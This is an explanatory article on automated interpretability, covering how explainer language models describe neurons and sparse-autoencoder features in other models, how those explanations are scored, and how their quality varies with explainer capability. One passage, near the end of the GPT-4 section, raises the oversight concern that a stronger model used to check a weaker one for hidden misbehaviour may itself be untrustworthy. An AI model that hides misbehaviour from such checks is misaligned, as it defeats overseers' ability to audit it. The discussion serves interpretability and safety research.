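# How the quality of neuron and feature explanations depends on the capability of the explainer model

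## How does one language model explain a unit inside another, and how is the explanation scored?

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in ordinary words what a small part of another language model responds to, and a further model tests the description by making predictions from it. The method exists because language models have so many parts. The GPT-2 model that OpenAI studied in 2023 has 307,200 neurons, and a person labelling them by hand would have to look through a page or more of text for each. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach. When announcing the work, OpenAI predicted that the descriptions should improve as language models do, because language models write them. Checking that prediction requires a measure of description quality, and the measures in use are less straightforward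 than they look.

### Neurons, features and the three models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and the number in that position is the neuron's activation on the token. A high activation means that the neuron is responding to something about the token in its context. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they are active in largely unrelated contexts, so a short phrase can't describe them well.

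Researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the model's activations at a token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original activations from the nonzero ones. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, called a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs with up to 131,000 features on one model, a few dozen of which are active on a typical token. Explaining a feature takes the same steps as explaining a neuron, so "unit" can mean either.

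Three models take part. The subject model contains the unit. The explainer receives text excerpts with the unit's activations and writes an explanation, usually a phrase or a sentence. The scorer uses the explanation to predict where the unit is active. A researcher can upgrade any of the three without changing the others, though in practice one model often fills two of the roles. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, mostly used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, as both explainer and scorer. If a stronger model replaces it in both roles and the scores rise, the explanations could be better, or the scorer could be better at using them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer while changing the explainer.

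An explainer's capability is its general ability, which studies approximate by parameter count, model generation or position on a benchmark index. None of these measures is specific to explaining units.

### From a body of text to an explanation

Researchers first run the subject model over a large body of text and record each unit's activation on each token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, split into pieces of 256 tokens. Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of such text, so some may never fire even in a sample this large, which leaves the explainer with no examples to work from.

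The next step is to choose exemplars, the excerpts that the explainer will receive. Bills and colleagues took the five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was most active. Paulo and colleagues used forty 32-token excerpts, sampled from across the range of activation strengths. This choice limits what even a perfect explainer could find out. For example, if a unit fires strongly on "stop" after "don't" and more weakly on "stop" after "won't", the top excerpts may contain only "don't", and an accurate description of them would leave out the weaker case.

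The exemplars then go into a prompt, along with their activations in a readable form. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the original method, which sets negative activations to zero, scales positive ones to a range of 0 to 10, and rounds them to whole numbers. Bills and colleagues' prompt listed one token per line with its number beside it. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, switched to running text with double angle brackets around the active tokens. Paulo and colleagues used a version that gives the activation strength of each bracketed token after the excerpt.

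Their prompt also instructs the explainer to keep the answer short, to summarise the pattern instead of listing examples, and to commit to one interpretation. It includes a few worked examples. One puts idioms such as "over the moon" in brackets and ends with an explanation about common idioms with a positive sentiment. The explainer replies in the same format, with the explanation on the last line. The scorer receives only that line of the reply and none of the exemplars.

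### Testing the explanation

An explanation that fits the exemplars may still fail on other text, so scoring uses held-out excerpts, which weren't used to write the explanation. EleutherAI treats the explanation as a classifier, a rule for sorting text into places where the unit is active and places where it isn't. Suppose a unit fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, because it matches all the true cases (high recall) but also many false ones (low precision). The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow, because it matches only true cases (high precision) but misses the ones with "won't" (low recall).

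Bills and colleagues tested explanations by simulation. Their scorer is a simulator: for every token in an excerpt it predicts how active the unit will be, on the same scale of 0 to 10. More exactly, it produces a probability for each level, and the prediction is the weighted average. If the simulator puts 10% on level 0, 70% on level 1 and 20% on level 2, the prediction is 1.1. The simulation score is then the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, spells out the calculation, which in simplified notation is

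$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $y_i$ is the prediction for it, $i$ runs through all tokens in all excerpts, and the bars mark averages over those tokens. The calculation pools the tokens of every excerpt first, which gives a different number from working out a correlation for each excerpt and averaging those. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the truth, and 0 is what guessing yields. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, leaves $r$ unchanged. The simulator has to get the pattern right and can get the units of measurement wrong. If it predicts the same level everywhere, the formula divides by zero and there is no score at all.

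Choosing excerpts for this test is difficult because a typical unit is inactive nearly all the time on randomly chosen text, which leaves little activity to correlate. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts where the neuron is most active. The notes also describe a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs and measures how far the model's output shifts. The score is 1 minus the ratio of that shift to the shift caused by substituting the neuron's average activation. Ablation scoring takes much more computation, and correlation became the usual substitute.

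*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents explaining and then simulating as the classical pipeline. Simulation is slow because the scorer must produce a number for every token. EleutherAI proposed two tests that need less compute, in which the scorer only answers yes or no.

In detection, the scorer is given the explanation and a few whole excerpts, and must pick out the excerpts that activate the unit. It does not have to identify the token responsible. EleutherAI's first version used fifty activating excerpts per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and twenty random excerpts that did not activate the feature.

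Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees excerpts with some tokens in brackets and judges whether the bracketed tokens fit the explanation. Implementations differ in how they create the incorrectly bracketed examples. EleutherAI first made them by bracketing random tokens where the feature was inactive, in excerpts where it was active elsewhere. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their explanations and scores, brackets random tokens in excerpts where the feature is not active at all. Both results are called fuzzing scores. An explanation that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, which is one reason to run both.

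With fifty activating excerpts and twenty silent ones, a scorer that always said yes would be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage:

$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all positives}}+\frac{\text{true negatives}}{\text{all negatives}}\right)$$

Always saying yes now scores ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as flipping a coin. Some researchers, including van der Ben and colleagues, instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly picked positive item is rated higher than a randomly picked negative one. Chance is again 0.5. A detection score of 0.6 is therefore poor, whereas a simulation score of 0.6 reflects a fairly close match.

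All these tests check an explanation against activations on existing text, apart from ablation scoring. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, split the question into four measures, with an "evaluating" language model doing the scorer's work:

- Clarity: text that the evaluating model writes to fit the explanation should activate the unit more than ordinary text does. The measure is |2 × AUC − 1|, so chance is 0 and perfect separation is 1.
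- Responsiveness: among natural excerpts, those that the evaluating model rates as clearly expressing the concept should activate the unit more than those without it (same formula).
- Purity: the unit's strongest activations should fall on the concept and on nothing else, which Puri and colleagues measure by average precision, the precision at each activation threshold weighted by the recall gained there.
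- Faithfulness: turning the unit up or down should make the subject model write more about the concept. If $R_0$ is the share of outputs with the concept when the unit is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ the largest share that any setting achieves, the score is $(R_{\max}-R_0)/(1-R_0)$, or zero if that is negative.

The four scores can differ for the same explanation. An accurate explanation of one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings may score well on clarity and badly on purity. Much of the low purity score is then due to the neuron having several meanings, which no explainer could fully describe in a short phrase.

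### Five tokens, worked through

For example, an invented unit might fire strongly on "stop" and faintly on "music" in the excerpt "I won't stop the music", with each word as one token. One explainer describes the unit as "the word stop after a negation", and another as "phrases about refusing to do something". The same simulator then uses each explanation to predict the unit's activations.

| | I | won't | stop | the | music |
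|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from the precise explanation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the broad explanation | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The true activations average 2, so their deviations from the mean are −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0, and the squares sum to 48. The precise predictions also average 2, with deviations of −2, −1, 7, −2 and −2 and squares that sum to 62. Multiplying the two deviations for each token and adding the products gives 52. The score is 52/√(48 × 62), or about 0.95. The same calculation for the broad explanation gives 10/√(48 × 20), or about 0.32. The precise explanation misses the activation on "music", but this lowers its score very little because the large activation on "stop" dominates the sum.

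A weaker simulator might be given the same precise explanation but fail to identify exactly which word "after a negation" refers to. If it predicts 0, 9, 9, 0, 0, the score drops to 0.53, even though the explanation is the same. If its predictions from the broad explanation match those of the stronger simulator, the gap between the two explainers shrinks from 0.63 to about 0.20, so a weak simulator can hide most of the difference that a better explainer makes.

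The score depends just as much on the choice of excerpts. With the good simulator, we can add a second excerpt of five tokens about something unrelated, on which the unit is silent and both explanations lead to predictions of zero. The precise explanation's score barely changes, to 0.96, while the broad one's rises from 0.32 to 0.51, because the score now also reflects how well the explanation separates refusals from unrelated text. If the second excerpt is instead "I won't sell the house", the unit is still silent, but the broad explanation again leads to predictions of 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, and its score falls to 0.21. The precise explanation leads to a stray prediction of 1 on "won't" and still scores 0.95.

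Detection scores depend even more on the choice of negative excerpts. When the unrelated excerpt is the only negative, both explanations lead to correct answers on the two excerpts and score 1, so the two explainers look equally good. When "I won't sell the house" replaces it, the broad explanation leads to a yes for both excerpts, and its score drops to 0.5, the level of chance.

Fuzzing on the first excerpt also depends on how active a token must be to get brackets. Chen reports that Neuronpedia's code sets the threshold at 30% of the excerpt's highest activation, which is 2.4 here, so "stop" gets brackets and "music" does not. A wrong version might bracket "the" instead. With the precise explanation, the scorer can accept the correct version and reject the wrong one. Under the broad explanation, "the" belongs to a phrase of refusal as much as "stop" does, so a scorer that follows it literally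 accepts both versions and scores 0.5.

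## What did the first comparison find, with explainers up to GPT-4?

The first evidence on explainer capability dates from May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4 with smaller explainers and found that more capable explainers wrote better explanations, though quality rose slowly from a very low level. They also asked people to write explanations and tried the method on subject models of different sizes. Both experiments affect how much one can conclude from the improvement.

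### The curve and its height

The main subject model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 normally served as both explainer and simulator. In the size experiments, as Atkinson and Feucht summarise them, the researchers scaled one of the three models at a time, so a stronger explainer faced the same simulator as a weaker one. (A separate experiment showed that larger simulators also do their job better.)

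OpenAI reported that the average score rose with the explainer's capabilities, and Atkinson and Feucht call the improvement slow. GPT-4's explanations averaged about 0.15, according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to Explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University. Guesswork scores 0, so if all the explainers were scored the same way, the total improvement from guesswork to GPT-4 was only about 0.15.

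If we scale and shift the simulator's predictions to best fit the true activations, they account for a share $r^2$ of the variance in those activations, where $r$ is the score. For a neuron that scores 0.15, that is only about 2%. At a score of 0.8 it is 64%, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of such explanations as covering most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour.

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (0.33%, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*) had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Even with perfect scores, these would add only 0.003 to the average, so nearly all of the 0.15 average comes from explanations that partly predict their neurons. The lecture slides present one such explanation as a success. GPT-4 described a neuron as responding to "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly", and the explanation scored 0.42. OpenAI added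 that most of the neurons above 0.8 were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many of the interesting ones.

The researchers also checked whether people judged higher-scoring explanations to be better. According to *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining Large Language Models"), a Chinese blog post that quotes the paper at length, labellers saw the same excerpts and activations as the simulator, with colours marking the activations, and then rated and ranked five candidate explanations. GPT-4's explanations of a given neuron were so similar that the researchers had to vary the prompt to get a useful spread. People generally preferred the higher-scoring explanations, so the upward curve probably reflects an improvement that a reader would notice.

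Explanations that scored 0.9 on correlation averaged only 0.6 on ablation when the text mixed top-activating and random excerpts, and 0.3 on random excerpts alone. Even the best explanations therefore left out much of what their neurons contribute to the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later reported high error rates among the most confident explanations.

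A software error slightly affects all of these figures. In August 2023 the team disclosed in release notes (reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms) that it had run the GPT-2 models with a different implementation of GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. For GPT-2 Small, a smaller model in the same series, the median discrepancy in activation was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Every explainer presumably worked from the same slightly wrong activations, so the error is unlikely to have changed their ranking.

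### What human writers achieved

Contractors wrote the explanations for the human baseline, after some of the researchers had written an earlier set. According to the lecture slides, the human explanations scored 0.18 on average and GPT-4's scored 0.15. The human average is a fifth higher than GPT-4's, but the difference is only 0.03, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale.

For two neurons, GPT-4 listed the kinds of word on which the neuron was active but missed how those words related to the text before them. It described one as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", an explanation that scored 0.14. The human explanation was that the neuron fires just after a misspelling. GPT-4 described the other as responding to numbers, ordinals and possessives, where a person had noticed that it fires when a pattern breaks. *Neuropsychology and Explainability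 of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) gives the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5 as an example of such a break. Bills himself found the pattern-break neuron, so that explanation probably shows what a researcher can do with time to investigate, which is a higher standard than the contractors' average.

The prompt may have encouraged this kind of mistake. It asked the explainer to complete a sentence beginning "the main thing this neuron does is find", which suggests an answer naming a single category of words. If the neuron was active on fewer than 20% of the tokens, the prompt also repeated the active tokens without the words around them. In one example, the repeated tokens are "together" at activation level 3, "ness" at 7 and "town" at 1, and the expected explanation is "phrases related to community". Such a list helps when the active words share a meaning, but not when the preceding word causes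 the activation. A more careful explainer could still have found that cause in the full excerpt, which the prompt also included. Leo Gao, another of the researchers, noticed early on that the explanations tended to be too broad.

OpenAI took the human advantage as a sign that there was room for improvement, and listed larger explainers among the ways to raise scores. It also suggested having GPT-4 revise its explanations using counterexamples, and training subject models with different activation functions. But it warned that some neurons might be impossible to describe succinctly, or might represent concepts for which people have no words.

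### Weak explainers, or neurons with no short description?

Two different situations could produce the same curve up to GPT-4, with scores that rise with the explainer's capability but stay low. In the first, every neuron has a short description that would score close to 1, but GPT-4 is bad at finding it. Better explainers could then raise the average from 0.15 most of the way to 1. In the second, most neurons respond to such a mix of things that even the best short description would score 0.2. The average would still rise with the explainer, and GPT-4 could still score 0.15 and the contractors 0.18, but nearly all of the possible improvement would already have happened.

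The human baseline shows that explanations could score higher than GPT-4's. How much higher is unclear, because contractors aren't the best imaginable explainers and their explanations were also scored using an imperfect simulator. The best evidence that the explainer limited the scores is that people understood some neurons that GPT-4 did not. But the neurons themselves may also have been hard to explain. Bills and colleagues wrote that the typical neuron "appeared quite polysemantic", and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* repeats their description of neurons that respond to "five or six different things with no discernible pattern".

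It is possible to work out roughly how much damage several meanings would do. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly and equally often on $k$ unrelated things and is silent otherwise. The explanation captures exactly one of them, and the simulator applies it perfectly. If the neuron is active on a share $q$ of all tokens, the score is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{k-q}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\quad\text{for small } q$$

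With five meanings the score is about 0.45, and with six about 0.41. The neuron would need around 44 meanings to bring it down to 0.15, so five or six tidy meanings can't explain the average by themselves. Either GPT-4 and its simulator often failed to capture even one meaning, or the neurons' activity was much messier than this calculation assumes. Probably both were true, but the calculation doesn't show how much each contributed.

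Bills and colleagues also kept GPT-4 as the explainer but, instead of explaining individual neurons, searched for directions in the model's activations that it could explain. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and had the simulator predict its activations from the explanation. They then adjusted the direction so that its true activations correlated better with those predictions, got a new explanation, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average explanation score of 0.718 on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that 0.718 is higher than about 98.5% of the neurons' scores.

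This improvement of 0.57 is nineteen times the gap between the contractors and GPT-4. The design partly explains it, because the search moves each direction towards whatever the explanation predicts. Still, it shows that when a unit had a short description, GPT-4 could write a high-scoring explanation and a GPT-4 simulator could use it. Scores also rose with different activation functions in the subject model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the neurons. For GPT-2's neurons, the choice of unit looks like a bigger obstacle than the explainer's ability, although neither experiment rules out that a much better explainer would find patterns that GPT-4 and the contractors both missed.

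In *New OpenAI Paper*, a forum thread from May 2023, one commenter expected GPT-6 to be able to explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. Another replied that this assumes such explanations exist, which is doubtful for polysemantic neurons.

### Larger subject models

When Bills and colleagues increased the size of the subject model, the scores fell. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet", in contrast to the slow gain from larger explainers. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, and the scores within GPT-2 XL do decline with depth. The effect of size is hard to check with the public data, because the team used a slightly different method for GPT-2 Small than for GPT-2 XL and warned that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

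Researchers in automated interpretability hope that explainers and subjects will advance together. If both grow, scores rise only when the gain from the better explainer exceeds the loss from the larger subject. In 2023, scores rose slowly as explainers improved and fell steeply as subjects grew. The explainer was also much larger than the subject. Atkinson and Feucht cite an unconfirmed estimate of 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4, over a thousand times as many as GPT-2 XL has. No explainer can have that advantage when the subject is one of the largest models in existence.

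Participants in the forum thread disagreed about whether explaining a larger model requires a more capable explainer. One argued that a larger model has more neurons to explain, but that each explanation need not be more complicated, so any explainer above some fixed level of ability might be good enough. Another replied that a more capable model uses more sophisticated procedures, which should take more intelligence to understand. The first participant responded with a toy example in which every neuron performs a simple operation on two neurons in the layer below. A neuron in layer 32 would then be hard to understand from scratch but easy for someone who already understood the 31 layers beneath it.

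That response may be right about networks in general, but it does little to support this method. Bills and colleagues explained each neuron only in terms of the input text, without using what they had learned about earlier layers. They therefore had to explain every neuron in layer 32 from scratch, which is the hard version of the task even in the toy case. A method that built explanations layer by layer might lose less explanation quality as the subject model grows.

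The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* points out that using a stronger model to check a weaker one for hidden misbehaviour is also a problem when nobody knows whether the stronger model is trustworthy. OpenAI's researchers hoped that smaller, trusted models could eventually do the explaining. But their results are evidence against this plan, since smaller explainers wrote worse explanations and larger subject models were harder to explain.

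## How much better are explanations from larger open models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

By 2024, researchers could test explainers on SAE features, which can be described briefly more often than the GPT-2 neurons OpenAI used in 2023. They could also compare explainers of increasing size by using Meta's open Llama models, whose parameter counts are public. Two groups published scores, and both found that a model with 8 billion parameters (8B) writes fairly good explanations and a 70B model writes somewhat better ones. The groups differ on whether two closed models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, improve on the 70B model at all.

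Every explainer in the two tables came out in 2024, from GPT-4o in May to Llama 3.3 in December, so the tables extend the 2023 curve by about a year and a half.

### Llama, Claude and a human on the same features

EleutherAI published an early comparison in July 2024, using an SAE with about 132,000 features for GPT-2. Language models explained 350 of the features, and one of the researchers, Gonçalo Paulo, explained 35 by hand. Llama 3 70B scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing. The team concluded that better models write better explanations, and that open models do "somewhat worse than closed models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet". It presented the scores only as a graph, so the size of that gap is hard to state.

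Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, then ran a larger test with more than 500 features. The features almost certainly came from an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, because the row for their usual explainer is identical to the row for that SAE. For each feature, the scorer judged 100 excerpts that activate it, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that don't.

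The scorer was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, quantised to four bits per parameter to save memory. The table does not name the scorer in every row, but the researchers label the rows where the 8B model did the scoring, and they confirm in the text that the 70B model scored the 8B model's explanations in the other rows. The same model therefore scored the explanations from the 8B model, the 70B model, Claude and the human on detection and fuzzing.

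The researchers also computed an embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to answer questions. A small network with 400 million parameters converts the explanation and each excerpt into lists of numbers. The score is the AUC from ranking the excerpts by similarity to the explanation.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |
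| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The fuzzing, detection and embedding figures are medians over features. The simulation scores and the human's results cover only 100 features.

On fuzzing, the 8B model's explanations score 0.19 higher than a random explanation, and the 70B model's score 0.25 higher. The 8B model therefore achieves about three quarters of the 70B model's gain over a random explanation with less than an eighth of the parameters. Replacing the 70B model with Claude lowers the fuzzing score by 0.01 and raises the detection score by 0.01.

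Paulo and colleagues concluded that larger explainers help but that the improvement "tends to saturate". However, they had developed the prompt and the rest of the setup for Llama 3.1 70B, which somewhat favours Llama in the comparison, and they thought Claude might do better with a prompt tuned for it.

The exemplars may also have limited Claude's explanations. Each was only 32 tokens long, and the researchers acknowledged that such short excerpts make it hard to identify features with complex activation patterns. If a feature depends on something fifty tokens earlier, neither Claude nor the 8B model is shown the cause, so their explanations may be equally incomplete.

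The case for saturation is also weaker on measures other than fuzzing and detection. On embedding, Claude leads the 70B model by 0.03, the same margin by which the 70B model leads the 8B model. Puri and colleagues cite the same research and name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best explainer in that research, which is correct for detection and embedding but not for fuzzing.

On simulation, the human scores 0.36 and Claude 0.30, so better explanations than Claude's evidently exist, at least for some features. The human scores 20% higher than Claude, the same relative margin by which OpenAI's contractors beat GPT-4 on GPT-2's neurons, though the exact size of the lead is uncertain because the comparison covers only 100 features. On fuzzing and detection, however, the human scores about the same as Claude and the 70B model, which could mean that all of them have found nearly everything a short explanation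 can express.

Explanations that tie on fuzzing and detection aren't necessarily equally good. EleutherAI warned after its GPT-2 experiment that people don't always write explanations with these scores in mind, and that explanations people find good might need different measures. For instance, a person may prefer a general description of a feature to a list of the words that activate it.

Fuzzing scores also vary much more between features than between these explainers. With the 70B model as explainer, the middle half of the features score between 0.67 and 0.86, a range three times as large as the gap between the 8B and 70B medians. The type of unit also has a large effect. Paulo and colleagues used the same explainer and scorer on Gemma 2 9B's neurons, counting a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active on a token. The median fuzzing score was 0.62, compared with 0.76 for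 the SAE features. That difference of 0.14 is more than twice the 70B model's gain over the 8B model, and it fits the 2023 evidence that GPT-2's neurons were a bigger obstacle than GPT-4's limitations.

### Six explainers from 1B parameters to GPT-4o

Puri and colleagues compared more explainers, using different measures. They used their FADE framework to score explanations of 1,000 randomly chosen features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The features very probably came from an SAE with 16,000 features in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, because the scores closely match those they report elsewhere for that SAE. The evaluating model was always GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o.

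In their standard setup, the explainer received 15 exemplars drawn randomly from the 1,000 excerpts with the strongest activations. Curly brackets marked the active tokens. The prompt included instructions to focus on those tokens and to answer "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the excerpts had no coherent theme.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
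|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o has the highest score on every measure except faithfulness, and the researchers describe Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini as close alternatives. Purity rises by 0.38 and responsiveness by 0.24 between the 1B model and GPT-4o. The 8B model already achieves about four fifths of both increases, but only half of the increase in clarity.

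But the 1B model probably makes the early gains look larger than they are. Puri and colleagues report that it frequently failed to keep to the required format, which is a line beginning "Concept:" followed by the explanation. When that happens, the pipeline may give the evaluating model nothing, or a fragment that doesn't describe the feature. The resulting low score reflects the model's failure to follow instructions, and doesn't show whether it identified the pattern in the excerpts.

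Formatting failures could account for the entire gap between the 1B and 3B models, by a rough calculation, although the 1B model probably writes worse explanations too. Suppose the 1B model's correctly formatted explanations were as good as the 3B model's, and the rest scored zero. A failure rate of about 24% would then explain its clarity score, and a similar rate would explain its responsiveness score, but its purity score would require about 43%. The 43% rate could still fit all three scores, because clarity and responsiveness use an absolute value, so an irrelevant explanation will usually score somewhat above zero on them.

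Without the 1B model, the improvement is smaller and more gradual. From the 3B model to GPT-4o, purity rises by 0.12, clarity by 0.10 and responsiveness by 0.07. Purity rises by 0.05 from the 3B to the 8B model, 0.04 from the 8B to the 70B model, and 0.03 from the 70B model to GPT-4o. These gains shrink even though the 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model. Clarity, however, does not improve from the 3B to the 8B model, and 0.07 of its 0.10 gain comes between the 70B model and GPT-4o.

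### Why the two comparisons disagree about the closed models

Paulo and colleagues found almost no improvement beyond the 70B model, while Puri and colleagues found a small one. Part of the disagreement comes from the scales. Fuzzing, detection and embedding scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection, whereas clarity and responsiveness run from 0 to 1. Doubling a fuzzing, detection or embedding score and subtracting 1 puts it on the longer scale, so differences between explainers double too. (Purity is missing from the comparison below because its chance level depends on how many of the excerpts contain the concept.)

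| Measure | 8B to 70B | 70B to closed model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (Paulo and colleagues) | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Detection (Paulo and colleagues) | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Embedding (Paulo and colleagues) | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Clarity (Puri and colleagues) | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Responsiveness (Puri and colleagues) | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

The closed model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first three measures and GPT-4o for the other two. Rounding in the published scores could change the doubled differences by up to 0.02. This bound doesn't establish whether gaps this small are meaningful.

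Four of the five measures rise by 0.10 to 0.12 between the 8B model and the closed model. They differ mainly in where the rise occurs. Fuzzing and detection level off by 70B, embedding rises equally from 8B to 70B and from 70B to the closed model, and clarity rises more in the second step. Whether explainers appear to keep improving beyond 70B therefore depends on the measure used.

A likely reason is that scoring well on clarity requires a more precise explanation. The inactive excerpts in a detection test are random text, and Paulo and colleagues point out that the test can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context, because the word is unlikely to occur in the inactive excerpts. Adding the right context to an explanation that already names the right word therefore barely raises its detection score. Paulo and colleagues also cite work in which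 many explanations couldn't distinguish a feature from very similar ones.

Clarity is a harder test because GPT-4o mini has to write new text that activates the feature, using only the explanation. One feature in Puri and colleagues' examples responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but the explanation was just "belt". From that explanation, a model will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are still high because both depend on how the evaluating model rates existing excerpts, and the excerpts that activate the feature contain the word "belt".

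Another feature is active on some occurrences of "self" in program code. Its explanation mentions the token "self" and object-oriented programming, and scores 0.93 on responsiveness and 0.81 on purity. Clarity is low because the explanation doesn't specify which occurrences activate the feature. If a better explainer identified them, clarity could rise a lot, but responsiveness could rise by at most 0.07.

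EleutherAI had seen the same weakness in its GPT-2 experiments. When it had a model write ten examples from each of 300 explanations, a significant fraction of the explanations led to no examples that activated the feature. The team couldn't tell whether the explanations lacked essential context or the model had failed to write suitable examples. Either way, this kind of test leaves more room for improvement than detection does.

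If better explainers are better because they are more precise, they should help most with narrow features. Larger SAEs tend to have narrower features, because they divide the subject model's activity among more of them. When Puri and colleagues went from an SAE with 16,000 features to one with 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, and they suspected that the explainer had trouble putting the finer concepts into words. But Paulo and colleagues found that the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 with 16,000 features to 0.76 with 131,000. Both results make sense if narrower features are easier to tell from random text but harder to describe exactly. They also suggest that GPT-4o's advantage could be larger on a wide SAE than on the small one that Puri and colleagues appear to have used to compare their six explainers.

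Precision doesn't explain Claude's gain on embedding, though, since that test also uses random inactive excerpts. Claude may have chosen words closer to the excerpts' subject matter. Wording seems to affect this measure. When Paulo and colleagues asked Llama to reason step by step before answering, its embedding score fell by 0.03 while its fuzzing score stayed the same.

Each setup may also favour particular models. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and scored explanations in the comparison where it did about as well as Claude. GPT-4o mini was the evaluating model in the comparison where OpenAI's models did best on clarity. Its explanations score the same as Llama 3.3 70B's on responsiveness and purity, and 0.04 higher on clarity, the only one of the three metrics for which GPT-4o mini writes the test examples. It might follow its own explanations more accurately, so part of the apparent gain on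 clarity may be due to the scorer.

With improvements this small, price becomes a reason to use a weaker explainer. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that explaining a million features cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, excluding scoring. Cheap models remained common in later work. For example, van der Ben and colleagues compared only Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini as explainers. The experiments in *SAGE* (2025) used the stronger GPT-5 for both the new method and the baseline, so they don't measure how much the stronger explainer contributes.

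### Better explanations of when a feature is active, but not of what it does

Faithfulness follows a different pattern from the other FADE measures. It rises from 0.10 for the 1B model to 0.17 for the 8B model and 0.19 for Llama 3.3 70B, then falls back to 0.17 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's explanations score higher on clarity and purity than the 8B model's, but are no better at predicting what happens when someone turns the feature up.

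In this test, the subject model continues each of 50 passages for 30 tokens while the researchers set the feature to various multiples of its highest observed activation, from −50 to 50. GPT-4o mini then judges which continuations express the concept in the explanation. If the concept never appears when the feature is off, a score of 0.17 means it appears in eight or nine of the 50 continuations at the most effective setting.

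Faithfulness is a noisy measure, so the 70B model's small lead probably means little. Puri and colleagues report what looks like the same standard setup in several tables. Clarity, responsiveness and purity are identical each time, but faithfulness varies from 0.16 to 0.21, which is more than the gap between the 3B and 70B models.

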